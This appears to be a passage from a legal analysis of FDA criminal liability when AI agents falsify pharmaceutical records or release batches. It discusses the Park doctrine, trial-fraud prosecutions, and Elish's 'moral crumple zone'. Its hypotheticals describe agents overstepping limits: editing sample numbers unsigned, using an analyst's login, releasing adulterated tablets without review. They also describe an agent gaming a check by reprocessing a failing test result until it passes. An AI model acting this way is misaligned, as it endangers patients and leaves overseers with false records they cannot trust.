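Staff at Tellus Clinical Research, a clinic in Miami, invented medical records for people who weren't taking part in its trials. A nurse practitioner received 46 months in prison and an assistant coordinator 30 months, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Clinical researchers sentenced to prison after faking trial data*. Two other coordinators received 40 and 24 months, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Medical study coordinators jailed for falsifying clinical trial data* (2022).

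But in May 2023 a jury acquitted the clinic's chief executive and another employee of all charges (Indest, *Jury Finds Miami Clinical Drug Trial Company Not Guilty*). It convicted the doctor in charge of the study of making false statements to FDA inspectors but acquitted him of conspiracy and fraud (Mealey's, *Primary Drug Investigator Convicted Of Making False Statements To FDA*, 2023). In such a case, prosecutors must show more than that a manager ran the place where the falsification happened.

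Some people in charge do go to prison. A doctor who led a fabricated trial of an asthma drug for children was sentenced to 63 months, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Doctor and Study Coordinator Sentenced to Prison*. The Justice Department also announced a 71-month sentence for the co-owner of another Miami clinic, whom a jury had convicted. In November 2026, *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials* (Weaver, 2026) reported the conviction of another doctor and several research employees.

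Lighter sentences are also common. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) describes a doctor who received three years of supervised release and a $10,000 fine for falsely telling FDA that he had been present at every patient visit in two asthma trials. His offence is a useful comparison for reviewers of an agent's work because he falsely claimed to have taken part in something.

### The wrong release under the four arrangements

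If the agent only drafted the deviation report, then Brandt, who signed it, and the head of quality, who signed the release, are both accountable under the firm's policy. Brandt's criminal risk depends on what he did before signing. He made a mistake if he compared the report with the test record but didn't think to check the label, whereas if he signed the report as "reviewed and approved" without ever opening the file, he made a statement he knew was false.

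The agent lab-agent-02 changed the sample number under its own account, and nobody signed the change. Novak and the second reviewer still had to sign the corrected test record, so they answer for accepting it. Brandt answers for giving the agent its task if the firm's policy says so. If they all acted honestly, none of them has committed an offence that requires intent, even though the record is false.

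When the agent uses Novak's login, the log shows that Novak changed the number because she had misread the label. The firm might discipline her for carelessness or accuse her of falsifying the test. A prosecutor would have to prove that she made the change and meant to mislead, and the log would look like good evidence that she made it. If she let the agent use her login, she broke the firm's access rules, but that doesn't mean she invented a result. If managers told analysts to work this way, the firm should investigate the managers first.

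One commenter on the proposed rule told FDA that computer crime laws didn't address the misuse of signatures when nobody had gained unauthorised access. Misuse by an agent that Novak had let into her own session could easily be such a case. FDA said it would consider recommending legislation in light of experience.

Under a standing authorisation, the head of quality never considered the batch, so the tablets are adulterated regardless of their weight. She can't plausibly claim to have been powerless, since she could have kept the decision herself. Whether she meant to mislead FDA depends partly on the record. If she arranged for her name to appear under "reviewed and approved" on files she would never open, a prosecutor could argue that she meant to mislead. If the record names release-agent-01 and cites her authorisation, the release is still unlawful but hard to call fraud.

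The firm has shipped adulterated tablets in every case. An officer who had the authority to prevent it may be guilty too.

### When nobody intended the falsehood

Using an agent does not change the firm's strict liability, which never depended on what anyone knew. It makes little difference to an officer's liability, because an officer who relies on an agent is in much the same position as Park, who relied on subordinates. The officer could have required a person to check the label, restricted the agent's access or decided not to use it.

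The "powerless" defence would probably be strongest for a fault that nobody could have found in time, such as one caused by the supplier changing the model overnight without notice. A prosecutor could still ask why the firm agreed to a contract that allowed this. An officer's position is worse if the firm has tested its reviewers, found that they miss four errors in ten, and done nothing. The test results would then resemble Park's letter about Philadelphia. Avoiding such tests wouldn't be safe either, because Burger held that officers have a duty to look for violations.

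Offences that require intent are harder to apply when an agent creates the false record. The employees who falsified results at Able had to know what they were doing. But if a manager tells an agent to close every open deviation by Friday, the agent might reprocess a failing result until it passes, without the manager knowing. That record would be as false as Able's, but the law doesn't treat software as having criminal intent.

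If the manager had told the agent to produce a passing result, the intent would be the manager's, and the saved instruction would be strong evidence of it. Courts can also treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, which could apply to a manager who suspected what the agent was doing and avoided checking. But if the manager was honest and gave a careless instruction, there may be nobody to convict of falsification.

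A previous conviction can take the place of intent. HHS lists 14 criminal offences under FDA's regulations. Seven are strict liability, and the other seven require either specific intent or a previous conviction under the Act. An officer already convicted over one release by an agent could therefore face a felony charge over another, even without intending to mislead anyone.

So strict liability still applies when an agent acts, but prosecutors may not use it much. Marler Blog's *Eighteen Cases in Forty Years*, by a lawyer who sues food companies, counts few criminal cases in that industry under the same Act, as its title suggests. In May 2025, an executive order described criminal enforcement of strict liability regulatory offences as "generally disfavored". Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* explains that the order also strongly discourages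 referring offences that aren't on a published list. The strict liability offences are on that list, so officials can still refer them.

A year after the order, HHS wrote that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or wilful misconduct, and that it would evaluate alternatives to strict liability. This is awkward where an agent acted, because there may be no person with the required state of mind. Ropes & Gray expects that prosecutors may find misdemeanour cases less attractive and that the government may rely more on civil cases. The Justice Department has also dissolved the branch that coordinated enforcement of the Act, and many experienced staff have left.

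Daoust and Johnson, in *United States v. Winslow*, cite the prosecution of three executives of Magellan Diagnostics, which had concealed a fault in its lead tests, as continued use of the Park rule. The case is weak evidence for strict liability, because the chief executive and chief operating officer admitted intent to defraud and mislead, and the third executive admitted making false statements. Individuals still face charges under the Act. The Justice Department's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026) reports that the owner of a prescription business pleaded guilty in October 2026 to causing the shipment of misbranded drugs. That case wasn't about false records.

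### Blame without control

The main argument for always holding a named person responsible is deterrence. A company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and Daoust and Johnson explain that the government brings cases against individuals partly because fining the company may not deter others. A manager who expects to be held personally responsible also has a reason to refuse a bad agent before it harms anyone. Frankfurter's comparison still holds, since patients have even less chance than the manager to find out how the agent works.

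Justice Murphy dissented in Dotterweich's case, writing that guilt is personal and that courts shouldn't convict someone for an act he took no part in and knew nothing about unless Congress has clearly said they can. He thought Dotterweich might properly answer to his company and its shareholders for mismanagement instead.

In a related objection, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. A reviewer who has to approve 400 agent entries in a day could easily end up in this position.

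In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can't always predict or control what a learning machine will do, and that it is unfair to hold them responsible for actions they couldn't control. He concluded that if society uses such machines anyway, it will face a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm the machines do.

Elish's objection is strong when applied to the reviewer but much weaker for the person who decided that one reviewer should approve 400 entries a day. Under Park, a court would have to consider who had the authority to prevent the violation, which is generally the person who set that workload. A firm's policy under 11.10(j) starts with the signature, so it points to the reviewer. The firm also conducts the first investigation itself, and it may prefer to find that one employee was careless, as Ava did over a test that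 its own procedure told staff to leave out.

The firm could have foreseen that an agent with no access to the label would sometimes get the sample number wrong, though Matthias is right that it may have been unable to predict this particular error. Whoever let the agent edit the number can fairly be held accountable for that decision. It would be unfair to punish that person for deliberately falsifying the record, so Matthias's responsibility gap remains for offences that require intent.

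### The owner, the person who set the authorisation and the supplier

As the owner of lab-agent-02, the head of laboratory systems can answer for letting it correct sample numbers without seeing the label. She shouldn't have to answer for Brandt's instruction, which she never saw. Her rank doesn't necessarily rule out prosecution, because Frankfurter didn't limit a "responsible share" to senior officers. But prosecutors would have to show that she had the power to prevent the wrong release.

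The head of quality answers for the terms of any standing authorisation she sets. If her criteria let the agent treat a batch as routine once the agent itself had closed the deviation report, she is responsible for approving a bad rule. If the plant's director imposed the arrangement over her objections, the director should answer as well. The firm should keep a record of such objections, since otherwise only her name will appear on the authorisation.

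The supplier may know more than anyone at the drug firm about how the agent fails. In 1997 FDA called it "vital" for a vendor's staff to have suitable qualifications, but it aimed the training requirement in Part 11 mainly at people who develop systems inside the firm. The firm can't satisfy FDA by blaming the software it chose.

As Frankfurter described it, the Act does exempt someone who receives a product in good faith with a signed guaranty, from a supplier in the United States, that it isn't adulterated or misbranded. A wholesaler could use such a guaranty from the tablet firm, but the firm can't get one from its AI supplier, because the supplier provided software and the firm made the tablets itself.

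A prosecutor might argue that the supplier helped commit the offence. Frankfurter wrote that everyone who aids and abets it is equally guilty. But aiding a crime normally requires intending to help it happen, which would be hard to prove against a company that sells a general-purpose model. The argument would be stronger against a supplier that knew its agent released batches without the required approval and helped a customer set it up that way.

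The firm is more likely to recover money under its contract with the supplier. It could ask the supplier to give notice of model changes, keep records for an investigation and pay part of the cost of a recall. It should check any limit on the supplier's liability before signing, because a recall could cost far more than the software.
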